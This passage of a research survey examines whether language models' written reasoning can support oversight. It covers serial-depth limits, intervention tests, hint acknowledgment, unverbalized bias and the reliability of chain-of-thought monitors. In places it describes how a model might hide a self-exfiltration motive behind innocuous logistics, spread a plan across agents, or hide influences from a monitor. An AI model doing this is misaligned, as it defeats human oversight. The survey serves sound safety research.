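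To show what safety would take, Roger described a system of many language models that delegate work to one another in plain English. An oversight system summarizes the exchanges and flags the important ones for people. On critical tasks, several independent teams inspect each text before the next model receives it. If the models invent a new concept, the overseers pause the system until they understand what it means and where it came from. The system is safe because no single part is capable enough to make a plan for hiding information. It requires transparent text, so developers would have to prevent hidden messages in addition to relying on the hypotheses.

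### Why Roger dropped completeness and causal responsibility

Roger kept only one of Lanham's requirements, that the text must not hide crucial information. He considered completeness and causal responsibility overrated. He thought that a lack of transparency would be fatal only on complicated tasks, such as finding a plan to defeat humanity, and that a model can't do those in one pass. He replaced both requirements with a limit on what the model can compute. It must be unable to do extremely hard tasks without using at least some of the relevant steps it has written down.

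A model choosing between two suppliers might write a comparison that had no effect on its choice, or one that leaves out its bias toward one country. Lanham's requirements rule out both cases. Roger could accept both cases, because choosing a supplier is easy and a bad choice is not a catastrophe. Such a model would give many explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answers, and some would raise false alarms, but it could not plan a takeover without using its written reasoning.

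Relying on serial depth rather than completeness simplifies the problem, because developers can calculate a bound on a network's serial depth from its design, while nobody can verify that an individual text is complete. It is still uncertain how many steps a dangerous task takes, and for that Roger relied on an intuition and a comparison with neurons.

A model may also write down some relevant steps but not the incriminating ones. Suppose a model is trying to copy itself to an outside server. It has to find a machine with enough storage, split up the files and choose a time when network traffic is low. This planning may be too long for one pass, but on the page it looks much like planning an ordinary backup. The motive is short, and if the model can settle on it within a pass and write out only the logistics, Roger's condition holds but a monitor may still see nothing wrong.

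Roger would probably answer that the reasoning behind the motive is not short. He described a model that infers it is probably in training, concludes that doing well will protect its long-term goals from change, works out what the training rewards, and picks its next token accordingly. He expected this reasoning not to fit into one forward pass. Whether these four or so inferences take more than a hundred layers is an empirical question, and the early results are mixed.

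*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) looked for signs of the final answer inside models while they were still reasoning. On tasks such as deciding whether a count is odd or even, the precise answer appeared only one step before the reasoning ended, as Roger would expect. On questions that depend more on meaning, a rough idea of the answer sometimes appeared early. A motive may be more like a rough idea than a precise answer, which would make the first result less reassuring than it looks.

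An estimate for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is more worrying for Roger. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* estimates how long a task, measured in human working time, the model can do without written reasoning. In reply to a critic, the researchers recalculated the figure on the assumption that the model would fail three additional sets of very long tasks. The median was still 60 minutes, with a range from 11 minutes to 5.9 hours. In 2023, Roger had seen no convincing case of a language model doing well on tasks that take experienced people more than a minute of sequential thought. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a model can recall or compute in parallel what a person has to work through in order. Astra also did badly on some fairly short puzzles, including sudoku. Still, the estimate suggests that a single pass can replace much more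 human work than Roger had reason to expect.

### Habits, small harms and plans across many passes

Roger argued that learned heuristics would not enable a model to take over. A takeover requires a particular series of difficult actions, such as hacking millions of devices at once and manipulating key people. Training could build the right habits only by rewarding steps toward a takeover, and a model gets no reward for carrying out the first 1% of one.

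That is plausible for the takeover as a whole but less so for its parts. Models are rewarded in training for hacking as a task in itself, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as state of the art in cybersecurity. Training is also a very long serial computation whose results are stored in the network's parameters, where a model can use them in one pass. Sheffield and colleagues deliberately leave this computation out of their measure. They warn that a shallow model might learn from a deeper one's outputs to do things it could not have worked out itself. They also mention a method that trains a model to do several steps of its written reasoning in one pass without changing the network's depth. A limit on depth therefore restricts what a model can newly work out in a pass much more than what it can remember. A model acting on habit would still have to issue commands and send messages,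 which a monitor could catch, but there might be no written reasoning to read.

The argument does not cover harms that need little planning. Sheffield and colleagues apply it to what they call "serially-loaded concerning tasks", such as secretly running an unauthorized copy of a model inside the company that made it, or doing well in training in order to gain power later. They concede that models can do some bad things without much serial reasoning. In Roger's own example, someone asks whether they are right to think they should "nuke France", and a model that has learned to please people agrees, without any thought of manipulation. His solution was that people would know about this weakness and not ask such questions. That may work for a head of state with one momentous decision to make, but it won't work for millions of users who ask about their health or their marriage and don't notice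 that they have hinted at the answer they want. Lanham's completeness requirement was meant to expose this kind of influence, so Roger's simplification is a disadvantage here.

Roger's argument applies more easily to plans spread over many passes, as long as the system is a standard transformer. Information gets back to the lowest layers only through written tokens, so a plan that takes a thousand passes leaves a trail of text. Sheffield and colleagues extend this argument to systems that summarize their own work, keep written notes or exchange messages with other agents. If everything passes through text, the whole system is still only as deep as one pass. But the trail may be hard to follow. Ten agents can each write a harmless-looking part of a plan, and a monitor that reads each part separately may never put them together.

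This protection disappears if a system can store or send its internal numbers directly. A model with such memory can read an item, work on it and save the result for later. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that the number of layers and tokens then no longer limits how deep the hidden computation can go. For agents that communicate through internal numbers, Sheffield and colleagues suggest a second measure, which is how much total computation a group of models can do without exchanging readable text. They think models would be easy to link in this way once developers had built ones that reason deeply without text.

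### The hypotheses and the systems of 2026

The claim that language models would be at the core has held up well so far. OpenAI attributes Astra to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, and the model can answer questions, write software and operate computers. But reinforcement learning matters much more than it did in 2023. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of capabilities rose almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the previous two. The acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. Roger contrasted systems built from language models with black-box agents trained by reinforcement learning. Developers have instead applied reinforcement learning to language models, and the models still write out their reasoning.

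The assumption about the transformer is in more doubt. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes reports that Astra uses recurrent depth, in which the network runs some of its layers several times before it produces a token. Roger's ceiling ties the number of layers to the number of parameters, but repeating layers adds no parameters. Running 100 layers 20 times would reach a depth of 2,000 layers, though each repetition still takes computation.

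OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the OpenAI models just before it, which may have been shallower than GPT-4. They add that Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier OpenAI models, for unclear reasons. Even so, a model three times as deep as the deepest open model would have the equivalent of about 550 ordinary layers, well below Roger's ceiling.

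Other designs could go far beyond it. COCONUT, an experimental method from Meta, feeds the network's final internal state back into its first layer in place of a token, so 1,000 steps of reasoning make the hidden computation 1,000 times as deep. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, produces many tokens at once and refines them over up to 48 rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates that its hidden depth could be 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary Gemma model if people can't interpret what passes between rounds, but only 1.1 times if they can. In practice the model stops after 12 to 16 rounds, which cuts the larger figure to about a third. DiffusionGemma's developers argue that they can often interpret what passes between rounds. Sheffield and colleagues doubt that they could still do so in larger models, and class the design as greatly increasing hidden depth.

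Roger treated his hypotheses partly as goals. He thought people were more likely to survive the first AGIs if the hypotheses were true, so he favoured building powerful systems out of language models over other routes. Sheffield and colleagues want AI companies to track the hidden depth of their models and publish it. A company that keeps its designs secret could report it as a multiple of the depth of a published model.

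## Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

Lanham wanted written reasoning to be causally responsible for the answer, a requirement that Roger considered overrated. Experimenters test for it by intervention, changing the text while the model and the question stay the same. If q is the question, c the reasoning and a the answer, they compare

P(a | q, c) with P(a | q, c′)

where c′ is the altered text and P is the probability that the model gives answer a. Probabilities matter because a model may answer differently on two runs even if nobody has touched the text.

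The result can fall anywhere between two extremes. At one, the answer depends entirely on c, so if an experimenter swaps in the reasoning from another question, the model gives the answer to that other question. At the other, the answer is settled before the model starts writing, and changing c has no effect. Researchers call such reasoning post-hoc because it justifies a conclusion already reached. Between the extremes, c influences the answer but doesn't fully determine it. An ordinary chain of thought can fall anywhere in this range, since the model still has the question in its input when it answers and can use either the question or c.

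### Four tests from 2023

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, which Lanham led at Anthropic, used four interventions. In one of its algebra problems, 30% of a fictional population own a TV, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model wrote that 24% of 30% is 7.2% and chose that answer from five options.

The simplest test is to cut the reasoning short and ask the model for its answer immediately. The experimenters started with no reasoning and added back one sentence at a time, asking for the answer at each step. If the model gives the same answer after the first sentence as it does after the full reasoning, the other sentences probably made no difference.

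In another test, a second model rewrites one sentence of the reasoning so that it contains an error, and the original model continues from there. In the TV problem, the second model changed 24% to 20%. The original model then calculated 6%, which wasn't on the list, and chose 4.67%. The mistake changed the answer, but the model did not follow its working exactly, because the correct answer, 7.2%, was slightly closer to 6% than 4.67% was.

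The other two tests check whether the reasoning helps through something other than its visible content. In the paraphrasing test, a model that isn't shown the question rewords the beginning of the reasoning, which should destroy any information hidden in the exact wording. The filler test replaces the reasoning with rows of dots, as Wei and colleagues had done. Paraphrasing hardly changed accuracy, and the dots again did not raise it. So when reasoning improved this model's answers, its ordinary content was probably responsible.

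The main experiments used a model with 175 billion parameters and eight multiple-choice tests. The two scores in the table are roughly the share of altered texts that changed the answer, averaged over the places where the experimenters cut or corrupted the reasoning.

| Test | Score for cutting | Score for mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
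| LogiQA (logic questions) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

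The model's answer after its full reasoning differed from its immediate answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% on the three science tests. Reasoning can also change answers without improving them. On LogiQA, it changed many answers but added one percentage point of accuracy, and on HellaSwag it lowered accuracy.

The effect of written reasoning also varied with model size. On seven of the eight tests, it changed the answers of a model with 13 billion parameters more often than those of one with 175 billion. Models with fewer than 13 billion gained little or no accuracy from reasoning, so they may not have been able to use it. To control difficulty directly, Lanham and colleagues then gave the models sums of 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers. Larger models changed their answers less often on the same sums, and all the models changed them less often on easier ones. A model seems to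 depend most on its reasoning when it can reason in writing but can't yet do the task without it.

These figures are now mostly of historical interest because the reasoning samples averaged four sentences, and the models were trained on human ratings to be helpful assistants, not to solve hard problems through long reasoning.

### Making the answer depend on the text

Researchers at DeepMind had already tried to design systems in which the answer has to come from the written steps. *Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2022) introduced the method Lanham later mentioned, which uses two model calls for each step. The selection call receives the question and a list of facts, and picks the facts for the next step. The inference call receives only those facts and draws a conclusion, which joins the list. For example, from "emily is a wolf" and "wolves are afraid of mice", it concludes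 that Emily is afraid of mice. After a fixed number of steps, the last conclusion is the answer.

When the model could write freely in the selection call, it often made up facts, so the researchers had it score each fact on the list and took the highest-scoring one. In the inference call, the model can't skip the reasoning and guess the answer, because that call never includes the question.

This didn't reduce accuracy in their experiments. On ten logic tasks, a model with 7 billion parameters got 59% right with selection-inference, 41% with an ordinary chain of thought and 3% when it answered directly. The 3% figure exaggerates the gain, because the model had to produce the exact wording of the answer. When it could choose from a list, it got 57% without any reasoning. Still, with selection-inference it beat the 44% scored by a model 40 times larger using a chain of thought. Small models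 of that time were poor at logic, so breaking the problem into easy steps helped them.

Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, built a fuller version. They trained separate models for selection and inference, and a third that scores unfinished chains of reasoning so that the system can search for a good chain. Another model decides when to stop and turns the last conclusion into an answer. When answering a multiple-choice question, this model sees the conclusion and the options but not the question itself. The design ensures that each step uses only supplied facts or earlier conclusions, but not that each conclusion follows logically.

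To check that the answers depended on the reasoning, the researchers gave the system facts from an unrelated problem. Its accuracy on school science questions fell from 72% to 9%. The accuracy of a comparison model, which wrote a proof and then answered with the question in view, fell only from 65% to 30%. Nearly half of the comparison model's correct answers could therefore have come from chance or from what it already knew, even though it wrote a proof before each one.

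The full system was again only slightly less accurate. When the researchers mixed irrelevant facts into the list, it got 73% of the science questions right. A version that wrote its proof in one go, with the same help from searching and stopping, got 76% but made up facts in 40% of the problems. Even with a perfect proof, the answering model got only 89% of these questions right. The system's more serious limitation is that someone has to supply the relevant facts.

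*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) measured how much accuracy a model loses when it answers general questions in the separate steps that Ought favoured. To work out whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore, the model first writes subquestions about when each band formed. It can write and answer these in one continuous text, or answer each in a separate call that doesn't include the original question. The paper compared both methods with an ordinary chain of thought on 1,200 questions from four tests.

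| Method | Accuracy | Answers changed by an inserted mistake | Accuracy lost after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, with examples | 79.7% | not applicable | 16.6 points |
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
| Subquestions in one text | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Subquestions in separate calls | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

Separate calls made the answers depend much more on the text, but lost 4.2 of the 6.3 points that a chain of thought had added. Some losses came from subquestions that made no sense without the original question. The model sometimes repeated these subquestions without fixing them. Radhakrishnan and colleagues thought training a model to work this way might reduce these losses.

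The last column shows what happened when the user said they believed a particular wrong answer. The model never wrote that this had influenced it. Writing subquestions in one text made the model three times as sensitive to inserted mistakes as a chain of thought did, but it also made the model easier to mislead with a suggestion. The suggestion can bias the answer by biasing the written reasoning, as in the one-sided case for supplier B. Separate calls reduce the problem because most of them never see the suggestion, but the final call sees the original question along with the collected answers and can still ignore those answers.

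### Answers settled early

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 instead write one long text with the question available throughout, so nothing in their design makes the answer depend on that text. *Reasoning Theater* examined R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI. It tested three ways of predicting the final answer at successive points in the reasoning: using a probe to read the model's internal states, making the model answer immediately, and having a second language model read the text so far and report whether it revealed an answer.

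On MMLU-Redux exam questions, both the forced answers and the probe's predictions were often correct from the start. When asked what "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe gave the same option more than 90% probability throughout, starting before R1 had written a word.

On harder questions, though, R1's answer took shape in the network and in the text at about the same rate. The researchers compared how fast the probe and the model reading the text improved as the reasoning went on, so a difference near zero means the rates were similar. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on the exam questions and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For GPT-OSS, it fell only from 0.435 to 0.227, so some of that model's reasoning on hard questions may also have come after the answer. Smaller models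 trained on R1's outputs settled on their answers later on the exam questions. In the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe did little better than chance until the second half of the reasoning.

A probe can predict an answer with high confidence before the answer is settled. On a question about Python, the probe reached 90% for an option that is correct in an older version of the language. R1 then wrote that the question specified Python 3, and both its text and the probe's prediction changed. Stopping R1 at 90% would have led to the wrong conclusion that the rest of its reasoning had no effect. Such reversals can't be common on easy questions, though, since stopping R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% saved 68% of its tokens on the exam questions and kept 97% of its accuracy.

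The researchers also looked at passages where the model reconsiders, backtracks or has a sudden realization. In 215 of R1's 522 responses to the exam questions, the probe stayed at 90% or higher throughout. Such passages made up 2.0% of the steps in these responses and 4.5% in the others. The researchers take this difference as a sign that the passages are genuine. It is good evidence that they often accompany real uncertainty, but R1 also writes them when the probe finds none. The timing also varied, with the text tending to change after the probe did in some combinations of model and test and before it in others.

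### When a model ignores, corrects or follows a mistake

The probes show when an answer becomes predictable, but not whether changing the written reasoning would change the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) tested this by taking reasoning that had led to a correct answer, corrupting one step, deleting everything after that step and making the model continue. Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 then gave a wrong answer in 4% of cases on school maths problems, 22% on MMLU and 41% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of hard reasoning tasks.

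Difficulty for the model seems to matter most, as it did in 2023. The kind of mistake also varied, with wrong numbers in the school maths problems and false statements in the other tests, but wrong numbers led to wrong answers in 65% of cases on harder arithmetic, against 4% on the school problems. Within MMLU, where the format and the kinds of mistake were the same throughout, the rate ran from 8% in high-school psychology to 54% in global facts. The overall figure for BIG-Bench Hard is probably too high. In a random sample, human annotators found that the model had followed the mistake in 24% of cases, while the study's own labels gave 44%.

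On BIG-Bench Hard, a model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 followed mistakes in its written reasoning in 17% of cases, compared with 66% for Meta's Llama 3.1, a model of similar size without that training. This could mean that the reasoning model relies less on its text, or that it uses the text closely enough to detect the error and correct it. Lanham's mistake test can't distinguish the two, because the answer stays the same in both cases.

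Jia and Mu used a language model to judge whether each continuation ignored the mistake or corrected it, but the judgments depended heavily on how they worded the instructions. The model classified 4% of Gemma's correct answers as ignoring the mistake under one wording and 89% under another. Human annotators agreed best with the wording that gave 89%, so Gemma probably ignored most of the mistakes that it didn't follow. It is less certain whether the reasoning model did the same, because the comparison between models used a wording that overcounted corrections.

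Jia and Mu see one problem for monitoring on easy tasks, where the written reasoning has little effect on the answer, and another on hard tasks, where the model follows a wrong step before a monitor can intervene. The problem on hard tasks applies to a monitor that reads too late. Lanham proposed scanning the reasoning before the system acts on it, and this suits a model that follows its reasoning closely, because the step that leads to the bad action appears in the text. The problem on easy tasks is harder to answer, because if a harmful action is easy for the model, deleting the passage that recommends it may not stop the model from taking it.

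All three models in these experiments had between 7 and 9 billion parameters. A task that forces Gemma to rely on its text may be trivial for a leading model, so a developer can't use these percentages to decide which tasks are safe to monitor. The developer would have to repeat the test on the model in question.

### How much a test result proves

If changing the text changes the answer, the text had some effect on the answer in the altered situation, which may be unusual. In one test, Jia and Mu inserted a step saying that the answer is clearly "Golgi apparatus", which they note no model would write unprompted. A model's reaction to such a sentence might reveal little about how it uses reasoning it wrote itself. The result is more directly useful for predicting what happens when wrong information enters the reasoning from outside, for example from a faulty search tool.

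The model may also respond to a few words rather than to the argument around them. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) raised this possibility about a model that reasons in text before deciding how to move. Replacing its reasoning changed its decisions, but it might have copied "turn right" from the new text. The researchers therefore kept the description of the scene and reversed only the direction in the conclusion. Performance still got worse, though slightly less than before. This shows that the stated conclusion matters even when the rest of the text fits the scene. But the model could have copied the reversed direction too, so the experiment does not establish that it follows the argument.

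An unchanged answer is also ambiguous, because the written reasoning may still describe how the answer was reached. Someone who can add 29 and 57 mentally might write out the sum anyway. They would still answer 86 without the written work, but it might describe exactly what they did in their head. Lanham and colleagues similarly note that a model's post-hoc reasoning can be faithful, and that reasoning that affects the answer can be unfaithful. An unchanged answer does remove one reason for trusting the text, namely that the model had to use it.

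Tests with the same name can measure different things. The 2023 filler test measured whether dots improve accuracy, which would suggest that the model does useful work it doesn't write down. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) also replaces reasoning with dots, but checks whether a single answer changes. The reasoning scores 1 for faithfulness if the answer changes and 0 if it doesn't. If a model gives the same correct answer with its reasoning, with dots and with nothing at all, the original test shows no sign of hidden work, but the newer one scores the reasoning as unfaithful. The newer test uses only one set of three dots because earlier work had found that repeated filler gives less reliable measurements.

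To find out which test is better, researchers need cases where they already know how the answer was produced. Lanham and colleagues had none, so they didn't know how much weight to give each of their tests. Systems like Creswell and Shanahan's could provide some of these cases. Their answering model receives only the last conclusion and the options, so a good test should show that changing the conclusion has a large effect on the answer. For cases where the text has no effect, experimenters could record an answer before asking for an explanation. A test that fails on either kind of case is unreliable. Passing both would show that a test can detect whether text affects an answer, but not that it can detect whether the text is complete.

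## Does the reasoning mention everything that mattered?

Written reasoning can affect an answer and still leave out the factor that decided it. Lanham therefore also asked for completeness, meaning that the reasoning includes every step a person would consider important. Experimenters have mostly tested this by adding something to the prompt that could influence the answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. Their results depend heavily on what they count as a mention, because completeness has no exact definition.

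### What a complete account would contain

Written reasoning that was literally complete would include everything the network computed. If a model has 100 layers and each produces a list of 16,384 numbers, that is about 1.6 million numbers for each token. The model would need at least one token to write down each number, and each of those tokens would require another forward pass, which would produce another 1.6 million numbers to record, so the model could never finish.

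Asking for steps instead of numbers brings back the problem that nobody has a clear definition of a step. Barez, Wu and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, describe research on how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Some features inside the network work like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, while others calculate. A teacher could accept the model's written working as complete even if it didn't match this process.

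Sometimes the text shows that a step is missing. In another of their examples, a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 when it should be 13, then uses 13 to find the perimeter without mentioning the mistake. The model must have corrected the number outside the text.

Barez and colleagues propose a weaker requirement, that an explanation should disclose the relevant causes of the conclusion. It needn't match the internal computation one-to-one if it gives enough insight into how the model reasons on the task. An explanation that lets a reader predict the model's answer may still fail this requirement. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* points out that such an explanation may never mention the hint that led the model to its answer.

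A usable version of this condition is that the written reasoning should name the key factors. A factor is key if changing it would probably have changed the answer and if an overseer would want to know about it. Whether an overseer would want to know depends on what they are looking for, so nobody can settle that by studying the network.

A model asked which language people speak in Paris can recall "French" in one pass. If it answers without first writing that Paris is in France, it leaves out a step but no key factor, so the omission makes no difference to an overseer.

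The definition is harder to apply to a bias that the model doesn't treat as a reason. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 pairs of loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. In one pair, the model rejected one application and approved the other. It discussed the same ratio of debt to income both times. In the rejection it called the ratio an insurmountable concern, and in the approval it said the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed it. It didn't cite religion either time. The argument about debt may well have been causally responsible for each decision and still have omitted what made the model weigh the debt differently.

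Across 2,500 applications, Claude approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, which amounts to about 92 more approvals. The reported effect and its statistical significance imply that the decision differed between the two versions of an application in roughly 350 cases, and that more than a third of those differences went against the minority applicant. Some were probably due to chance, since the model answered each version only once. The bias is clear across the whole set, but nobody can say with confidence that religion decided a particular application, so it is hard to see how the reasoning in a single case could show the bias.

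### Planted hints

Experimenters who plant a hint know what the model's reasoning ought to mention. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the correct option was always in the same position. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that position on the next question, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their reasoning never mentioned the position, and when the pattern led them to a wrong option, they wrote detailed arguments for that option.

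Chen and colleagues applied the method to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a hint had changed the answer. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

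Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then again with each of six hints toward the same wrong option. Two of the hints were claims that a Stanford professor favoured that option and that the model had chosen it before. A third placed the option first in the list. The other three presented it as the answer in the question's metadata, the answer an automatic grader expected, or the answer in a key that someone had accessed without permission. Young counted only the cases in which the model switched to the suggested option. Another language model then judged whether the reasoning in those cases depended on the hint.

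In 10,276 such cases, the models acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was only weakly related to model size. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint 74.8% of the time, almost twice the rate Chen and colleagues found. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model.

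The measured rate of acknowledgment depended heavily on the counting method, even for the same texts. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the judge found acknowledgment in 53.9% of cases. A second method, which accepted any text with the right keywords and sent only the rest to other judges, found it in 97.3%. A model that writes "the professor says B, but let me check" has mentioned the hint without admitting that it relied on it. That mention may be enough for an overseer deciding whether to investigate, but someone who wants to know why the model chose B needs the stricter count.

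The models' reasoning most often acknowledged the hints that an overseer would worry about most. It acknowledged the answer key obtained without permission in 79.4% of cases, but the model's own supposed earlier answer in only 35.5%. Young also cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. However, Young's wording for the answer key included an instruction to use the information, which may have made the reasoning more likely to mention it.

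An overseer who read only the answers would learn far less. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in the reasoning in about 87.5% of cases but in the final answer in only 28.6%. For GPT-OSS 120B, it appeared in 93% of the reasoning texts and none of the answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found a similar difference across 10,506 cases. In 55.4% of them the hint appeared only in the reasoning, in 0.5% it appeared only in the answer, and in 11.8% it appeared in neither.

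Some models more often mention what influenced their answers when they reason for longer. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) tested GPT-OSS 120B at increasing levels of reasoning effort. In one condition, when the model followed a cue, its reasoning recorded the decision to do so 15% of the time at the lowest setting, then 60% and 82% as effort increased. The model followed the cue about as often at every setting. For several other models, more effort barely changed how often the reasoning recorded the decision.

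### An influence that passes through the text

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that these tests confuse two failures. Reasoning that doesn't mention a hint is incomplete, but it may still be part of how the hint changed the answer. To check, the researchers separated the hint's effect into two parts. Let q be the question, q_h the question with the hint, c and c_h the reasoning that the model writes in each case, and p the probability of the hinted answer. Averaged over many questions,

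direct effect = p(q_h, c) − p(q, c)

indirect effect = p(q, c_h) − p(q, c)

To measure the indirect effect, the experimenters remove the hint but keep the reasoning the model wrote after seeing it. If the hinted answer is still more likely than it was before the hint was introduced, the reasoning has carried some of the hint's effect.

When the hint was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect, through the written reasoning, was clearly above zero for three small models on all three sets of questions. A hint in the metadata mostly affected the answer directly. When the hint was a pattern of black squares marking the correct options, most of the effect went through the reasoning. For the larger Qwen 3 32B, however, the reasoning it wrote after a metadata hint made the hinted answer less likely.

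These results support the distinction between a text that has no effect and one that leaves something out, but mentions of the hint were measured roughly. The language model used to detect them found only 31% of those that human annotators had identified, so some texts counted as omitting the hint may have mentioned it. The researchers repeated two of their other tests on texts that contained none of the hint's words and got the same results.

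The same paper suggests that models often leave a hint out because written reasoning is a compressed account, and that they would mention it if given more attempts. When the hint was the professor's opinion, Gemma 3 4B had nearly a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 tries. But if every try had the same chance, that figure would require only 13% per try, and someone reading a single text would usually find no mention of the hint. An overseer who can run the model many times would do better. With the other two hints, extra tries hardly helped the small models.

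### Influences without a label

An artificial hint usually states an answer, which makes it easy to recognize in the reasoning. Arcuschin and colleagues searched for biases that nobody had planted. For each of three tasks (hiring, loans and university admissions), a language model read 30 sample applications and suggested attributes that might affect the decision. Their system then wrote versions of many applications with the attribute strengthened or removed, and compared the tested model's decisions on these versions.

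The researchers reported an attribute as an unverbalized bias if it shifted decisions significantly in one direction and the model cited it in its reasoning in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed. Even dismissing the attribute as "not a factor" counted as citing it. The method therefore misses a model that says religion is irrelevant but is swayed by it anyway, though an overseer would at least see religion mentioned.

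The researchers tested seven models and found unmentioned biases in all of them. In hiring, five models favoured women, and five favoured applicants with names associated with Black Americans, generally by 3 to 5 percentage points. QwQ-32B also favoured Spanish speakers for a job whose description didn't ask for any language. In the loan task, both Gemma models preferred applications in a formal tone. The researchers caution that other details in the applications may affect the apparent direction of a bias, and that some of these factors may be legitimate. To test their detection system, they gave a Gemma model 40 secret biases through its instructions, and the system detected 85% of them.

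Training a model to reason did not make it more open here. On loans, QwQ-32B cited almost exactly the same share of the proposed attributes as a similar Qwen model without reasoning training. Grok 4.1 Fast, the exception among the seven models, often speculated about an applicant's background and sometimes added that it was irrelevant to the decision.

Duzan and Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, asked whether such influences are harder to detect than deliberately concealed ones. They gave seven reasoning models two versions of each task. In one task, for example, the user either mentions in passing that people have criticized an airline's labour practices, or tells the model to let this criticism decide its choice of flight and to hide that it did so. A monitor based on GPT-5 then looked for the influence in the reasoning.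 The table gives the share of changed choices or ratings for which the monitor detected the influence.

| Task | Detail mentioned in passing | Model told to use and hide it | Mentioned in passing, with instructions to focus on relevant factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday choices | 16% | 62% | 5% |
| Rating essays, job applicants, patients and creative writing | 57% | 68% | 25% |
| Very hard exam questions | 5% for six models, 75% for Grok 3 Mini | 60% | not tested |
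| Choosing a software library | 93% | 94% | 57% |

On the exam questions, the "detail" was the position of the correct options in the worked examples, which always hinted at the answer, much as in the 2023 experiment. For everyday choices and exam questions, the models were much easier to catch when they were told to conceal something, because they tended to repeat the instruction in their reasoning. Tests that tell a model to misbehave secretly may therefore make monitoring look more effective than it is.

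The last column, which covers everyday choices, is more troubling for developers. Here the extra instructions told the model, as a careful developer might, to consider practical matters such as price and timing. The detail still biased the model's choices almost as often as before, but the monitor now found it in only 5% of those cases.

Duzan and Stickland also told the monitor which detail to look for, an advantage it wouldn't have in practice. But for the three Claude models, it had only summaries of the reasoning, and the full reasoning may have revealed more.

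### Whether the omissions matter for oversight

Barez and colleagues conclude that written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. In their hypothetical example, a self-driving car detects a cyclist but classifies the cyclist as a static sign and reports "no obstacles ahead", so its engineers look for the fault in the wrong place. They estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers that use chain of thought present it as a way to interpret a model. They would keep using chain of thought for communication, but want researchers to verify it against the network's internal workings.

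After a workshop on monitoring in July 2026, Christopher Potts, an interpretability researcher at Stanford, argued that models will never put all their computation into words, because every forward pass does far more than the token it produces can show. He would rather invest in tools for monitoring a network's internal states. He admits that an interpretability researcher might be expected to say this, and he doubts that the existing tools are good enough.

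Some evidence suggests that internal monitoring could find what the written reasoning leaves out. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, researchers translated the numbers in a network's middle layers into the words they most resembled. Words from the hint, such as "professor", appeared there while the model wrote reasoning that never used them. But the researchers knew which words to search for, and the presence of a word doesn't show that it affected the answer.

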